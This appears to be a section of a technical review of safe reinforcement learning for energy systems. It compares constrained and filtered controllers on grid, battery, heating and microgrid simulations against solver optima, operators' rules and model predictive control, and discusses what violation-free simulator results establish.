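Testing a range of limits would be practical on the simulated transmission grid. Pan and colleagues completed a training run of 20 million steps in under nine minutes on one graphics processor. At that speed, five runs at each of ten limits would take about seven hours per algorithm.

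## Simulation experiments checked against optimal solutions and operators' rules

In a small enough model, optimisation software can compute the best attainable reward under a safety limit, a figure that the experiments in the previous section lacked. Researchers can then work out how much of a controller's lost reward was unavoidable. Let J be the reward of a learned policy that meets the limit d, and let R(∞) be the best attainable reward with no limit. Then

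R(∞) − J = [R(∞) − R(d)] + [R(d) − J].

The difference R(∞) − R(d) is the loss due to the constraint, which no algorithm can avoid. The difference R(d) − J is the suboptimality gap, which a better algorithm, longer training or better settings could reduce. For the invented power line in the theory section, R(∞) is 10 and R(0.2) is 8. A controller that earns 7 at a limit of 0.2 is therefore 3 below R(∞), with 2 due to the limit and 1 due to poor learning.

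Calculating both parts requires two optimal solutions, one with the limit and one without. When no solver can find them, an established operating rule can serve as a weaker reference. If the rule meets the limit and has a higher return than the learned policy, the suboptimality gap is at least the difference between their returns.

### Planning problems with known optima

The nine tasks in SafeOR-Gym are well suited to checks against optimal solutions. In all but one of the test cases, demand, prices and equipment change in a predetermined way, so the commercial solver Gurobi can compute the best plan that satisfies every constraint. The exception is a maintenance task with random breakdowns. In that task, the solver has advance information about the breakdowns, so its reward is an upper bound that a real controller may be unable to reach.

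Ramanujam and colleagues trained eight algorithms with a safety limit of 25. Five were CPO, CRPO, FOCOPS, P3O and a Lagrangian version of TRPO. The other three reuse stored experience: SAC with a Lagrange multiplier, SAC with a PID-controlled multiplier, and a Lagrangian version of the older deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). A task counts as solved to "reasonable optimality" if at least one algorithm comes within 35 per cent of the optimal reward with a safety cost below 25. The solver's plans have no violations, while the learned policies are allowed a safety cost of up to 25. The best reward achievable under a limit of 25 is at least as high as under a limit of 0, so comparing a policy that meets the limit of 25 with the solver can understate how far the policy is from optimal, but not overstate it.

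Five of the nine tasks met this standard: managing inventory, maintaining compressors, scheduling power stations, operating batteries on a grid, and planning new power stations and lines. Blending, two versions of batch scheduling, and scheduling an air separation plant did not.

In the power-station task, the controller runs five generators for 24 hours. The safety cost covers generators that start or stop too soon or change output too fast, while unmet demand lowers the reward.

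| Controller | Operating cost, including penalties for unmet demand | Excess over the optimum | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver | 197,258 | – | 0 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 218,334 | 11% | 9.19 |
| FOCOPS | 220,312 | 12% | 0 |
| SAC with PID | 221,922 | 13% | 41.68 |
| CPO | 236,553 | 20% | 5.56 |
| CRPO | 236,989 | 20% | 8.55 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 298,228 | 51% | 153.06 |
| DDPG-Lagrangian | 337,153 | 71% | 108 |
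| P3O | 556,101 | 182% | 0 |

FOCOPS and P3O both had a safety cost of zero, but P3O's operating cost was two and a half times that of FOCOPS. A researcher who had tested only P3O might have concluded that avoiding violations is extremely expensive. The solver found a plan with no violations that costs 197,258, so the other 358,843 of P3O's operating cost is its suboptimality gap. P3O may have met the constraints by changing the generators' output as little as possible and leaving demand unmet, which the task allows at a price.

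In the inventory task, the controller orders goods for 30 days along 11 routes between suppliers, producers, distributors and a retailer. All eight algorithms finished with a safety cost of zero, but their rewards ranged from −14,387 to 7,599, compared with an optimum of 11,266. The task counts as solved if at least one algorithm comes within 35 per cent of the optimum. Only CRPO did, finishing 33 per cent below it, while CPO narrowly missed the threshold.

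Ramanujam and colleagues also tried two textbook reorder rules. The first orders a fixed quantity whenever stock, including goods on the way, falls to a set level. It earned a reward of 10,949, within 3 per cent of the optimum and 44 per cent more than CRPO. The second tops stock up to a target level and earned 7,610, about the same as CRPO. The paper doesn't report the rules' safety costs, so they may not have met the safety limit as well as the learned policies did. If the first rule did meet it, it closed about nine tenths of the gap between CRPO's reward and the optimum.

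### Why blending and batch scheduling failed

The blending test case is small, with two input streams, four blenders, two products and six time periods. Even so, no algorithm came close to the safety cost limit of 25. CPO, CRPO, FOCOPS, P3O and TRPO-Lagrangian had safety costs between 180 and 270 and earned almost nothing. SAC-Lagrangian earned 524, but with a safety cost of 33,597.

Ramanujam and colleagues blame the structure of the problem. Mixing is non-linear, and a blender may not take in and release material at the same time. A small change in the controller's action can therefore make an acceptable plan unacceptable, but the algorithms rely on small changes having small effects. The training records also show that as CPO, CRPO and TRPO-Lagrangian learned to keep tanks within their bounds, they broke the rule about simultaneous flows more often. The task adds all violations into one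 safety cost, so an algorithm can reduce the total by trading one kind of violation for another, without learning to run the plant.

A reward near zero suggests these controllers sold almost nothing. A plant that bought, moved and sold nothing would earn the same and could not break the rule on flows. Doing nothing may therefore have been safer than any learned policy, though Ramanujam and colleagues didn't test it.

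Batch scheduling adds delays. The controller decides how much material to process in each of three tasks over 30 periods, and each batch occupies equipment until it finishes. The simulator cancels a batch if the available material falls below the minimum batch size. If the minimum is 20 tonnes and only 19.9 are available, the task produces nothing, and the resulting shortage may appear only several periods later. Ramanujam and colleagues argue that such jumps and delays make the updates unstable and the multiplier noisy. Longer training might have helped with the slow learning they also report, since the runs on these tasks lasted between 7 and 22 minutes, compared with several hours for the power-station task.

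Part of the algorithms' failure may come from the way the simulator translates actions. In the first batch task, four algorithms finished with a safety cost of exactly 71, although their rewards ranged from −33 to −12. Such different policies are unlikely to reach the same figure by chance, so the task may have a built-in minimum safety cost. According to the paper's formulas, the simulator converts the controller's output into a batch size between the minimum and the maximum, and it adds to the safety cost whenever it has to change a request. A controller that cannot easily request an empty batch would then incur a safety cost each time the equipment is busy. The solver chooses batches directly, so it would not have this difficulty, and its plan would be the answer to a slightly different problem.

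### How a ranking can favour large violations

To rank the algorithms, Ramanujam and colleagues first discard any that another algorithm beats on both reward and safety. They give the rest a score

S = αR̃ − (1 − α)C̃,

where R̃ and C̃ are reward and safety cost, rescaled so that the lowest value in the task becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The weight α runs from 0 (only safety counts) to 1 (only reward counts). The algorithm with the highest score over the largest part of this range is the "best performing" one.

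In the maintenance task without random breakdowns, this procedure selects the two SAC methods. Their safety cost was 11,461, more than 450 times the limit. Only TRPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit, with a safety cost of 19.85.

The rescaling explains the result, because the score gives the limit of 25 no special weight. The highest safety cost in this task was 11,676, so FOCOPS's 616, almost 25 times the limit, becomes about 0.05. When the formula is applied to the published averages, TRPO-Lagrangian scores highest for α up to about 0.36, FOCOPS from there to 0.60, and the SAC methods above 0.60. The SAC methods win because 40 per cent of the range is slightly more than 36 per cent.

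The SAC methods' high reward is also a poor measure of good operation, because reward in this task counts the money spent on production and outside purchases, while unmet demand counts towards the safety cost. A controller can therefore save money by supplying too little, and SAC-Lagrangian had some of the highest rates of unmet demand. Ramanujam and colleagues acknowledge that rescaling can hide large differences in violations and favour methods with high reward. Ranking only the algorithms that meet the limit would avoid this.

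### An operators' rule on the power grid

No solver can find the best sequence of switching actions for a realistic grid over a month, so studies of grid control must rely on rules. RL2Grid, which Marchesini and colleagues developed with staff of the French, British and German grid operators, uses two rules taken from operating practice and earlier competition entries. Under the idle rule, the controller does nothing while every line is below 95 per cent of its capacity. Under the recovery rule, it uses these periods to return the grid to its original layout, one substation at a time. Under both rules, the learned policy takes over when a line passes the threshold.

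They measured the survival rate, the average share of a month-long episode during which the grid keeps running. The figures below are for PPO choosing among 50 switching actions.

| Grid | PPO alone | With the idle rule | With the recovery rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 nodes | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 36 nodes, with random line failures | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 118 nodes | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 118 nodes, with random line failures and batteries | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

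The idle rule leaves the grid and its limits unchanged, so PPO alone fell at least 0.25 short of the attainable survival rate on the 14-node grid. The rule helped other algorithms even more. It raised the survival rate of a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the value of each possible action, from 0.07 to 0.86. A controller that has to act at each of about 8,000 steps has many chances to disturb a healthy grid. The rule removes most of those chances and concentrates learning on the moments when a decision matters.

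Every run had 48 hours of computing time. The versions with rules completed fewer training steps in that time, because the rules take extra computation, but they still usually did better. On the larger grids, even the best version of PPO kept the power on for only about eight days of the month. Nobody knows how much longer the best possible controller could have kept it on, so the suboptimality gap there is unknown.

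### A constrained controller with worse overloads

Marchesini and colleagues also trained PPO-Lagrangian on the 14-node grid. One version had a limit on overloaded and disconnected lines, the other on unmet demand and parts of the grid breaking away. Both did poorly at keeping the grid running and often exceeded their limits. Their overloads were more severe than those of controllers trained without a limit.

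The paper suggests that the constrained controllers overloaded lines because they had trouble learning the task at all. This is plausible, since a poorly run grid has more overloads whatever its controller was trained to avoid. The idle rule's results support this explanation more strongly for the limit on unmet demand. An episode ends as soon as demand goes unmet or part of the grid breaks away, so any controller that survives the whole month has met this limit exactly. PPO with the idle rule survived 99 per cent of the month on average without being given the limit, so a controller can meet the limit with almost no loss of survival. Nearly all of the constrained controller's shortfall in survival must therefore be its own suboptimality gap.

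The same argument doesn't work for overloads, because a grid can keep running with some of its lines briefly above their limits. A low enough cap on overloads might conflict with the reward, and RL2Grid has no optimal solution for measuring the size of that conflict.

Differences in the set-up may also have contributed. For the tasks without limits, the paper describes the reward as including a fixed penalty for disconnected lines, so the controllers being compared may have learned from different rewards. It is also unclear which limits were used. The main text sets the limit on unmet demand to zero, while the appendix gives it as 50 and the limit on overloads as zero. A limit of zero would prevent the multiplier from ever falling. A limit of 50 on unmet demand would have no effect, because the episode ends at the first violation, with a safety cost of at most 2.

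Training PPO-Lagrangian with the same reward as PPO, first under a limit too loose to matter and then under tighter ones, would help separate these explanations. If it did worse than PPO even under the loose limit, the cause would be its implementation or settings. If its performance fell only as the limit tightened, the cause could be the limit itself or the difficulty of learning under it, and telling these apart would require a better reference.

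### Dividing a grid among several controllers

Real grids often have several control centres, each running its own area. In *MARL2GRID-TR*, Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues (2026) therefore divided the simulated grids among several learned controllers, each operating a group of substations. Their main method is multi-agent PPO (MAPPO), which uses information from the whole grid during training but lets each controller act on its own afterwards. They tested the trained controllers on two years of data and compared them with a controller that does nothing.

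| Controller on the 14-node grid | Survival rate |
|---|---|
| MAPPO, no limit | 0.79 |
| One PPO controller for the whole grid, no limit | 0.38 |
| MAPPO with a multiplier, limit on unmet demand and separated areas | 0.19 |
| Doing nothing | 0.18 |
| PPO with a multiplier, limit on unmet demand and separated areas | 0.04 |
| MAPPO with a multiplier, limit on overloads | 0.04 |
| PPO with a multiplier, limit on overloads | 0.01 |

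The best constrained version did about as well as doing nothing, and the others did much worse. As in RL2Grid, unmet demand or a separated area ends the episode, so an agent meets that limit exactly when it survives to the end. MAPPO succeeded without a limit, which again suggests that poor learning caused most of the loss. The figures aren't directly comparable with those from RL2Grid, partly because this simulator disconnects a line after three steps of overload instead of two.

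The constraint satisfaction that Marchesini and colleagues call promising may be misleading for the limit on overloads. The safety cost is a total over the episode, which ends when the grid fails. A survival rate of 0.04 corresponds to about 27 hours, and a rate of 0.01 to less than seven. A controller that blacks out the grid on the first day can meet the limit because it has little time to accumulate overloads. The multiplier may even encourage early failure, because ending the episode also ends the penalties. Measuring overloads per hour of operation would make the comparison fairer, and adding a safety cost for every hour lost to a blackout would remove the incentive.

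The idle rule, which had greatly helped a single controller, hurt performance here. During training, MAPPO kept the grid running for about 84 per cent of an episode without the rule but only about 20 per cent with it, close to the result of doing nothing. According to the paper, the controllers have to learn rare sequences of switching actions that work together across areas, and the rule leaves fewer opportunities to discover them. A rule that works well in one control arrangement may therefore be a poor reference for another.

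Learning was easier when the controllers adjusted generators and batteries instead of switching lines. On the 118-node grid, doing nothing gave a survival rate of 0.29, and a fixed rule that reconnects lines whenever possible gave 0.34. MAPPO reached 0.58 and a single PPO controller 0.67, both with the idle and reconnection rules built in. A multi-agent version of SAC with the same rules reached only 0.25, and because it had no safety limit to meet, a conflict between safety and reward can't explain the poor result. PPO was behind MAPPO after 3 million training steps and took the lead only after about 10 million.

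### A battery compared with model predictive control

Many industrial plants already use model predictive control (MPC). At each step, the controller computes the best plan over a forecast of the next few hours, carries out only the first action, and plans again with new information. MPC needs a model of the system but no training by trial and error.

Ghione, Randazzo and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Battery Storage Scheduling*, compared MPC with six controllers based on PPO. The task uses hourly 2023 data for an Italian transport hub with 22 megawatts of solar panels and a 10 megawatt-hour battery. The battery may charge only from surplus solar power and may not discharge more than the hub needs. The goal is to minimise the hub's net annual spending on electricity. The learned controllers trained on one day from each month, and the test covered the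 whole year, including those 12 days.

One version of MPC used the exact solar output and demand for the next 12 hours, while the other used the same forecasts as the learned controllers. During the test, the simulator replaced every invalid request with no action, so a violation here means a blocked request, not damage to the battery.

| Controller | Net spending in the year | Invalid requests, as a share of hours in which the controller tried to use the battery |
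|---|---|---|
| MPC with perfect foresight | €16.92 million | 0% |
| MPC with forecasts | €17.05 million | 25.2% |
| PPO with a bonus for valid actions and a safety filter | €17.13 million | 6.5% |
| P3O | €17.23 million | 79.3% |

The other four learned controllers spent between €17.10 million and €17.22 million, with invalid requests in 10 to 31 per cent of active hours.

Comparing the two versions of MPC helps separate the effect of uncertainty from the effect of learning. MPC with forecasts spent €134,000 more than MPC with perfect foresight, and the PPO controller with the bonus and the filter spent about €216,000 more. Roughly €134,000 of PPO's extra spending may come from not knowing the future. The remaining €83,000 reflects the learned policy, including any extra caution that kept its invalid requests low. This division is approximate, because MPC with forecasts isn't necessarily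 the best controller for the information it has. Even the version with perfect foresight plans only 12 hours ahead, so a longer plan might do better.

Ghione and colleagues describe the economic results of their controller and of MPC with forecasts as comparable because they differ by less than 1 per cent. But most of the €17 million pays for electricity whose cost the battery can't change. The €83,000 difference is large compared with the roughly €219,000 a year that the hub would save by filling the battery once a day and using the energy on site. This estimate is based on the hub paying 6 cents more for a kilowatt-hour than it would get for selling one at the same market price, and it leaves out energy losses and any gain from price changes during the day.

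MPC with forecasts made many invalid requests because it planned right up to the forecast limit. Over 80 per cent of its violations were attempts to charge with more solar power than was available. Leaving a margin for forecast errors, a common remedy, would probably have reduced these violations at some expense. The PPO controller, which was trained partly on a bonus for valid actions, had learned to leave such a margin, but nobody had built one into the MPC controller. The experiment therefore doesn't show that learning is inherently safer than MPC.

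Ghione and colleagues combine money and safety in a trade-off index. The hub's annual result is negative and the index uses its absolute value, so spending more money wrongly raises the score. The effect is small because spending varied by less than 2 per cent, and the index ranks the controllers almost entirely by their rate of invalid requests.

P3O's result may be due to a single setting. The method is supposed to strengthen its penalty while the policy exceeds the limit. In this version, the penalty weight starts at 0.1, and each update multiplies it by a factor that the paper gives as 0.1. If the experiment used that value, the weight fell to 0.01 after one update and 0.001 after two, so the penalty almost vanished while the controller was breaking the limit. P3O's many violations and high spending would then be weak evidence about the method and no evidence of a conflict between safety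 and earnings. MPC with perfect foresight had no violations and spent the least of all the controllers. A constrained controller's poor result can show that safety and reward conflict only if a solver or a good rule can't do much better under the same limit.

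## Experiments with filters that replace unsafe actions

The constrained controllers in the previous two sections had to learn to respect their limits, and many failed. A safety filter, which some papers call a shield, is separate from the policy. It checks each action before it takes effect and replaces any that would break a constraint. The policy can come from any learning method or not be learned at all. If the check is correct, the controller stays within its limits from the first step of training, which multiplier methods don't guarantee.

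### How a filter handles one action

A filter has to predict the consequences of an action, at least for the quantities that the constraints cover. Each decision takes four steps:

1. The policy observes the state and proposes an action.
2. The filter predicts the next state, or a range of possible next states if demand or weather is uncertain.
3. If every predicted state satisfies the constraints, the filter passes the action on unchanged.
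4. If not, the filter substitutes another action. It can choose the permitted action closest to the proposal, which is known as projection, or use a fallback such as an operator's rule.

A battery shows the difference between projection and a fallback. *Shielded Controller Units for RL with Operational Constraints Applied to Remote Microgrids* (Nekoei, Blondin-Massé and colleagues, 2026) simulates a microgrid with a battery that stores 672 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and can charge or discharge at up to 600 kilowatts. The battery loses 5 per cent of the energy in each direction, and its charge normally has to stay between 10 and 90 per cent. Suppose it is 25 per cent full, holding 168 kWh, and the policy proposes to discharge at full power for 15 minutes. This would deliver 150 kWh and, because of the losses, drain 150/0.95 ≈ 158 kWh from the battery. Only 10 kWh would remain, below the minimum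 of 67.2 kWh, so the filter rejects the proposal.

The battery can discharge 168 − 67.2 = 100.8 kWh, of which 95.8 kWh reaches the grid. Over a quarter of an hour, that is 383 kW. Projection therefore reduces the discharge from 600 to 383 kW, while a fallback that leaves the battery idle reduces it to zero.

### Leaving a safe action for the next step

The projected discharge leaves the battery at exactly 10 per cent, the minimum allowed. But suppose the only generator has just shut down and cannot supply power for another eight minutes, there is no wind, and the village needs 400 kilowatts. The filter has then allowed an action that leaves no safe next step, because discharging further would take the battery below its minimum and not discharging would leave the village without power.

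A filter therefore has to rule out states with no safe way forward, as well as states that break a constraint. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf and colleagues, 2025) defines an action as safe if every state it could lead to belongs to a chosen set of safe states. It also requires that a safe action exist at every later step. One way to meet this requirement is to choose a robust control invariant set, because from any state in such a set, some action keeps the system inside it under any disturbance within the stated bounds.

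For the battery, the bound might be that demand never exceeds 400 kilowatts. Supplying that much drains about 7 kWh from the battery every minute. If the generator will be back in k minutes, the battery has to hold at least 67.2 + 7k kWh. A minute later it holds up to 7 kWh less, but the wait is a minute shorter, so the condition is still met, and this continues until the generator takes over. For the full eight-minute wait, the battery needs about 123 kWh, or 18 per cent of its capacity. A filter that keeps this reserve would allow a discharge of only 170 kilowatts over the quarter of an hour, instead of 383.

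### Three filters on a heating system

*Safe reinforcement learning for multi-energy management systems with known constraint functions* (Ceusters, Ramirez Camargo and colleagues, 2022) is an early comparison of filters for energy systems. Every 15 minutes, a controller sets the output of a gas boiler, a heat pump, a combined heat and power unit, a heat store and a battery. The electricity grid covers any power shortage, but the site has no outside source of heat. The filter therefore checks only whether heat production matches demand to within 15 per cent.

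Two proposed filters, SafeFallback and GiveSafe, were compared with OptLayer, an earlier method that replaces each unsafe action the policy proposes with the nearest permitted one. SafeFallback replaces an unsafe action with one chosen by a simple rule, which runs the combined heat and power unit first and uses the boiler for the remaining heat. GiveSafe penalises the policy for an unsafe action and asks it for another until it proposes a safe one.

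All the controllers learned with twin delayed DDPG (TD3), a successor to the DDPG algorithm from the previous section. Each trained five times for 15 simulated years. The reward is a negative number that combines spending on energy with the mismatch between heat production and demand. The "utility" in the table is the trained unfiltered controller's loss divided by the loss of the controller being scored, so a controller with a utility of 50 per cent would lose twice as much as the unfiltered one.

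| Filter | Utility before training | Utility after training | Heat mismatch before training | Heat mismatch after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 100% | 146.0% | 21.0% |
| OptLayer | 77.8% | 104.0% | 15.6% | 10.4% |
| GiveSafe | 82.8% | 98.2% | 15.0% | 10.0% |
| SafeFallback | 94.6% | 102.9% | 7.0% | 10.1% |

Before training, the policy proposes random actions, so SafeFallback's high starting utility does not come from learning. Most of these actions fail the check, so the rule runs the site most of the time. *An adaptive safety layer with hard constraints for safe reinforcement learning* (Ceusters, Putratama and colleagues, 2023), a later study of the same site, tested the rule alone and found a utility of 97.2 per cent. The controller produced by fifteen years of unfiltered learning was only slightly better than this rule, which fits in a few lines.

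The filters still make a large difference early on. Without one, the controller needed about 85,000 decisions, or nearly two and a half simulated years, to match SafeFallback's starting utility. In that time a real site would have had long periods of far too much or too little heat.

Training also changed how the controllers used the tolerance. SafeFallback's heat mismatch rose from 7.0 to 10.1 per cent as its utility improved, because producing less heat saves energy.

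The methods also differ in how much computing they need. SafeFallback and GiveSafe only test whether an action is acceptable, while OptLayer solves an optimisation problem. On a laptop, OptLayer sometimes took more than six seconds to make a decision, and SafeFallback took at most a quarter of a second. Both are fast enough for decisions every 15 minutes, but a six-second delay would matter in faster control tasks.

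### Why a filter can raise reward

A filter can't raise the best attainable reward, because an unfiltered policy could always choose the same actions. Yet both OptLayer and SafeFallback ended with a higher reward than the unfiltered controller. Unless the difference was random variation, the unfiltered controller fell short of the best attainable reward. Its loss was 4 per cent larger than OptLayer's, so it was at least 4 per cent larger than the lowest attainable loss.

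A filter can help a controller learn by keeping it away from useless experience. The untrained, unfiltered controller mostly produced far too much heat, so much of its early data came from situations that no sensible policy would reach. With a filter, the controller learned from a site that was already running reasonably well. But Ceusters and colleagues also used different learning settings, including a discount factor of 0.9 without a filter and 0.7 with SafeFallback or OptLayer, so differences of 3 or 4 per cent could come partly from those settings.

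Adding a filter only after training may reduce performance. Walter and colleagues argue that a policy trained without a filter may come to rely on unsafe actions. When the filter blocks those actions, the policy can perform badly because it never learned a safe alternative.

A filter can make training harder by replacing different proposals with the same action. In the battery example, proposals of 400, 500 and 600 kilowatts all become 383 kilowatts and earn the same reward, so the policy can't learn which is better. Many designers therefore subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes. SafeFallback records two experiences in that case, one for the fallback action with its actual reward and another for the rejected proposal with a penalty. Experiments on a remote microgrid suggest that such penalties can also be harmful.

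### Encoding the rules of a remote microgrid

Nekoei and colleagues, some of whom work at the research institute of the Canadian utility Hydro-Québec, simulated an isolated village with a wind turbine, a battery and two fuel generators. Demand varies between 180 and 540 kilowatts. The reward is minus the sum of fuel consumption and weighted battery wear. The controller acts once a minute and must follow a long list of operating rules.

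A single filter for all these rules would be hard to design and check. Nekoei and colleagues therefore divide the work among "shielded controller units", each responsible for one device or group of devices.

| Unit | Rules it enforces |
|---|---|
| Battery | Charge between 10 and 90 per cent, with a small reserve for emergencies |
| Each generator | Three minutes of warm-up and five of cool-down; at least 30 minutes of running; output between 120 and 400 kilowatts, or 440 in an emergency; average output over 48 hours of operation no more than 70 per cent of capacity |
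| Both generators together | A fixed order for starting and stopping; the same percentage of capacity on each |
| Whole microgrid | Generation equal to demand at every step; wind before fuel |

The wind turbine also has a unit, but that unit has no rules to enforce. Each unit contains a simulation of the devices below it, so a higher unit can predict how the lower ones will alter its commands. An engineer can inspect each rule separately. The learned policy decides only whether to start a generator, stop one or leave them as they are, and how much power the battery should absorb or deliver.

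The hardest rule to enforce is the balance between generation and demand, because a generator that has begun to cool down can't deliver normal power for eight minutes. The top unit simulates the next nine minutes instead of computing an invariant set, and assumes that the generators start again as soon as they can. In one scenario, demand rises and wind falls at the fastest rates in the historical record, while the battery discharges at full power. In the other, demand and wind stay constant but the emergency reserves are unavailable. If either simulation shows a shortage, the filter changes the generator command as little as possible, from "stop" to "leave as is" or from "leave as is" to "start".

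After those nine minutes, the generators can probably power the village for as long as necessary, because the limit on their average output is 280 kilowatts each, or 560 together, slightly above the highest demand.

Nekoei and colleagues trained SAC controllers with this filter and tested them on 100 days. With similar battery wear, the controllers used 24 per cent less fuel than a rule that reproduces current industry practice, and the filter kept them from breaking any constraints. Choosing actions at random with the same filter gave poor results, so the fuel savings came from the learned policy.

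They also trained SAC without the nine-minute check and gave it a penalty for power shortages instead. It used more fuel than the filtered version, wore the battery slightly more, and still sometimes left the village short of power. A version with Lagrange multipliers avoided shortages but also used more fuel than the filtered one. As on the heating site, the filtered policy did better than policies with more actions available, so their extra fuel use reflects a failure of learning.

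On the microgrid, penalising interventions made the filtered controller worse. The penalised controller kept the generators running longer, which made interventions less likely but used more fuel. The best controller received no penalty. Ceusters and colleagues did use penalties, and their filtered controllers still beat the unfiltered one, but they didn't test the same filters without penalties. The microgrid comparison is therefore better evidence of what penalties do, though it covers only one task and one learning algorithm.

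### A one-step check on a transmission grid

Grid2Op's built-in simulation of the next step makes a simple filter easy to add. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) uses this simulation to reject any action that would bring a line too close to its thermal limit. It combines the filter with a two-level controller, in which a learned policy picks a general action and a lower level checks whether it is feasible. The stress test on the 14-node grid begins with the loss of a line and lasts up to 200 steps, or nearly 17 hours.

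| Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak line loading | Interventions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no filter | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| PPO with filter | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Hierarchical policy with filter | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The filter tripled the survival time of the PPO controller, but the average peak loading was still 14 per cent above the thermal limit (a loading of 1) that the filter was supposed to enforce. This is probably because the filter had no safe alternative to the actions it rejected. According to the paper's appendix, it replaces a rejected action with no action, so if losing one line has already overloaded another, the overload remains. The filter also checks only one step ahead, so it can't prevent an overload that develops later.

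Malik credits the combination of hierarchy and filter for the best result. But the filter intervened only once every four episodes of the hierarchical controller, so the policy must have been mostly responsible for that result. The stress test didn't include the hierarchical policy without a filter, a comparison that would have shown how much the filter contributed.

On a larger grid that none of the controllers had seen in training, even PPO without a filter survived all 200 steps. Its average peak loading was 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the filtered hierarchical controller, so this test shows almost no benefit from filtering. The paper's account of the experiment is also unreliable, because it gives this grid 59 lines in one place and 118 nodes in another, and connecting 118 nodes takes at least 117 lines.

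### What the guarantee depends on

Papers on filters often offer "hard" guarantees that the system will stay safe, provided that the filter's constraint functions are accurate, the forecasts are as good as it assumes, and disturbances stay within its bounds.

In the battery example, suppose ageing has doubled the loss on discharge from 5 to 10 per cent, but the filter still uses the old figure. It approves a discharge of 383 kW, which now takes 106 kWh out of the battery instead of 101. The charge falls to 9.2 per cent, below the limit, even though the filter worked as designed. OptLayer had a similar problem on the heating site. Its constraint functions were simple linear approximations, and before training its heat mismatch was 15.6 per cent, above the 15 per cent limit it was meant to enforce.

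SafeFallback and GiveSafe stayed within the tolerance in those experiments, but the published mismatches are totals over a week, so they don't show whether the filters met the tolerance in every 15-minute step. Ceusters and colleagues acknowledge that 15 per cent is a relatively loose tolerance.

A test in *CommonPower* (Eichelbeck, Markgraf and Althoff, 2024), a software package that derives filters automatically, shows the effect of a wrong forecast most clearly. A user describes each device with equations and states which quantities are uncertain. CommonPower combines the equations into one model of the system, then searches for the action that is closest to the proposed one while satisfying the constraints over the whole range of uncertainty. Engineers therefore don't have to design a new filter for every installation.

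In the test, a heat pump had to keep a building between 20 and 22 degrees for 48 hours, using the previous day's outdoor temperature as a forecast. The forecast was too warm for a long period. A controller that did not allow for forecast errors let the building leave the range after about 30 hours, while three controllers that did kept it within the range. All four used model predictive control, so the test shows the value of error bounds but not how well a filtered learned policy performs.

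Eichelbeck and colleagues treat the error bounds of a forecast as guarantees. If a forecasting method provides no bounds, CommonPower constructs them from the difference between the forecast and the true value, which a simulator can look up in advance but an operator can't. These bounds always contain the true value, so experiments that use them can't test how a filter would behave when its bounds are wrong. To save computing time, the package also checks the limits on power flows only for the expected course of events, so a forecast error could still overload a line.

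The remote microgrid's perfect record should also be interpreted cautiously. The filter's internal simulation had exact information about every device. Nekoei and colleagues describe one year of data, sampled training episodes from throughout that year, and don't mention keeping the test days separate. If the fastest historical changes in demand and wind come from the same year, no test day could exceed them. The absence of violations would then be good evidence that the filter's logic works, but we could learn little from it about how often a future day would fall outside the bounds. The test also left out December and January, when demand is often high in cold places.

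### Wider bounds and better models

A designer can make a guarantee more credible by widening the bounds, but this leaves the controller fewer permitted actions. If demand in the battery example could reach 540 kilowatts instead of 400, the reserve for eight minutes would rise from 123 to 143 kWh, and the largest permitted discharge would fall from 170 to 95 kilowatts, even on days when demand never went above 300. Uncertainty about the equipment has the same effect. In the first version of the example, with no reserve for the generator, allowing for losses of up to 10 per cent would reduce the permitted discharge from 383 to 363 kilowatts.

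Approximations can add to this. For a complex system, the filter usually can't compute exactly which states an action might lead to, so it uses a larger set that is certain to contain them. Walter and colleagues note that this permits fewer actions than necessary. If the larger set is too loose, the filter may find no permitted action even when a safe one exists.

The reward lost to this caution depends on the installation. On the remote microgrid, the filter assumed very unfavourable changes in wind and demand, yet the learned policy still used much less fuel than current practice. Nobody computed the best attainable reward with narrower bounds on those changes, so how much reward the filter's caution lost is unknown.

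Data can improve filters that are inaccurate or overcautious. Ceusters and colleagues (2023) expressed each constraint as the sum of a known formula and a correction that a neural network learned from the site's records. They retrained the network weekly for the first month and monthly after that. The average error for the heat pump fell from 3.64 to 1.14 per cent of its range, and for the heat store from 4.18 to 2.21 per cent.

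They also combined the two ways of replacing an action. The filter uses the nearest permitted action if it is within a set distance of the proposal, and otherwise switches to the fallback rule. The combined method raised utility before training to about 92 per cent, compared with 86.1 per cent for OptLayer in the same study. After training, it reached 103.2 per cent without the learned corrections and 104.9 per cent with them.

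The corrections increased reward but didn't reduce the heat mismatch, which was 2.4 per cent of the demand range without them and 2.5 per cent with them. Ceusters and colleagues explain that the controller saves energy by running the system at the limit of what the filter permits. An inaccurate filter also rejects some safe actions, and the resulting penalties lead the controller to stay further from the true limit. With a more accurate filter, it could operate closer to that limit.

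The learned corrections also don't provide the error bounds a guarantee requires. A mean error of 1.14 per cent allows for occasional errors many times as large, and a filter has to cover the largest error that can occur. The records come mainly from situations the site has already been in, so the corrections may be least accurate in a rare emergency. An operator could keep a margin for the remaining error, but would give up some of the reward that the better model made available.

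## What a safe result in a simulator establishes

Several controllers described so far finished their tests without a violation. PPO-Lagrangian never ran short of reserve on the simulated transmission grid, and the filtered controllers on the remote microgrid followed every operating rule for 100 days. Statistics can put an upper bound on how often such a controller would break its limits in the simulator. Whether the bound holds on the physical system depends on what the simulator leaves out or gets wrong.

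### How many clean days a claim needs

If a controller has a violation on a fraction p of days, and the days are independent, the chance of n days without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent and solving for p gives a 95 per cent upper bound on the violation rate, because at any higher rate the chance of n days without a violation would be below 5 per cent. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/n.

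The microgrid's 100 clean days therefore give a bound of 3 per cent, which still allows nearly one bad day a month. To claim at most one bad day in 10,000, a researcher needs about 30,000 clean days, which would take 82 years on a real grid. In the transmission task, where a day has 48 steps, Pan and colleagues measured 53,724 steps a second with 4,096 copies of the simulator running at once, so 30,000 days would take about 27 seconds. A single violation in n days raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and the researcher would need about 47,000 days to make the same claim.

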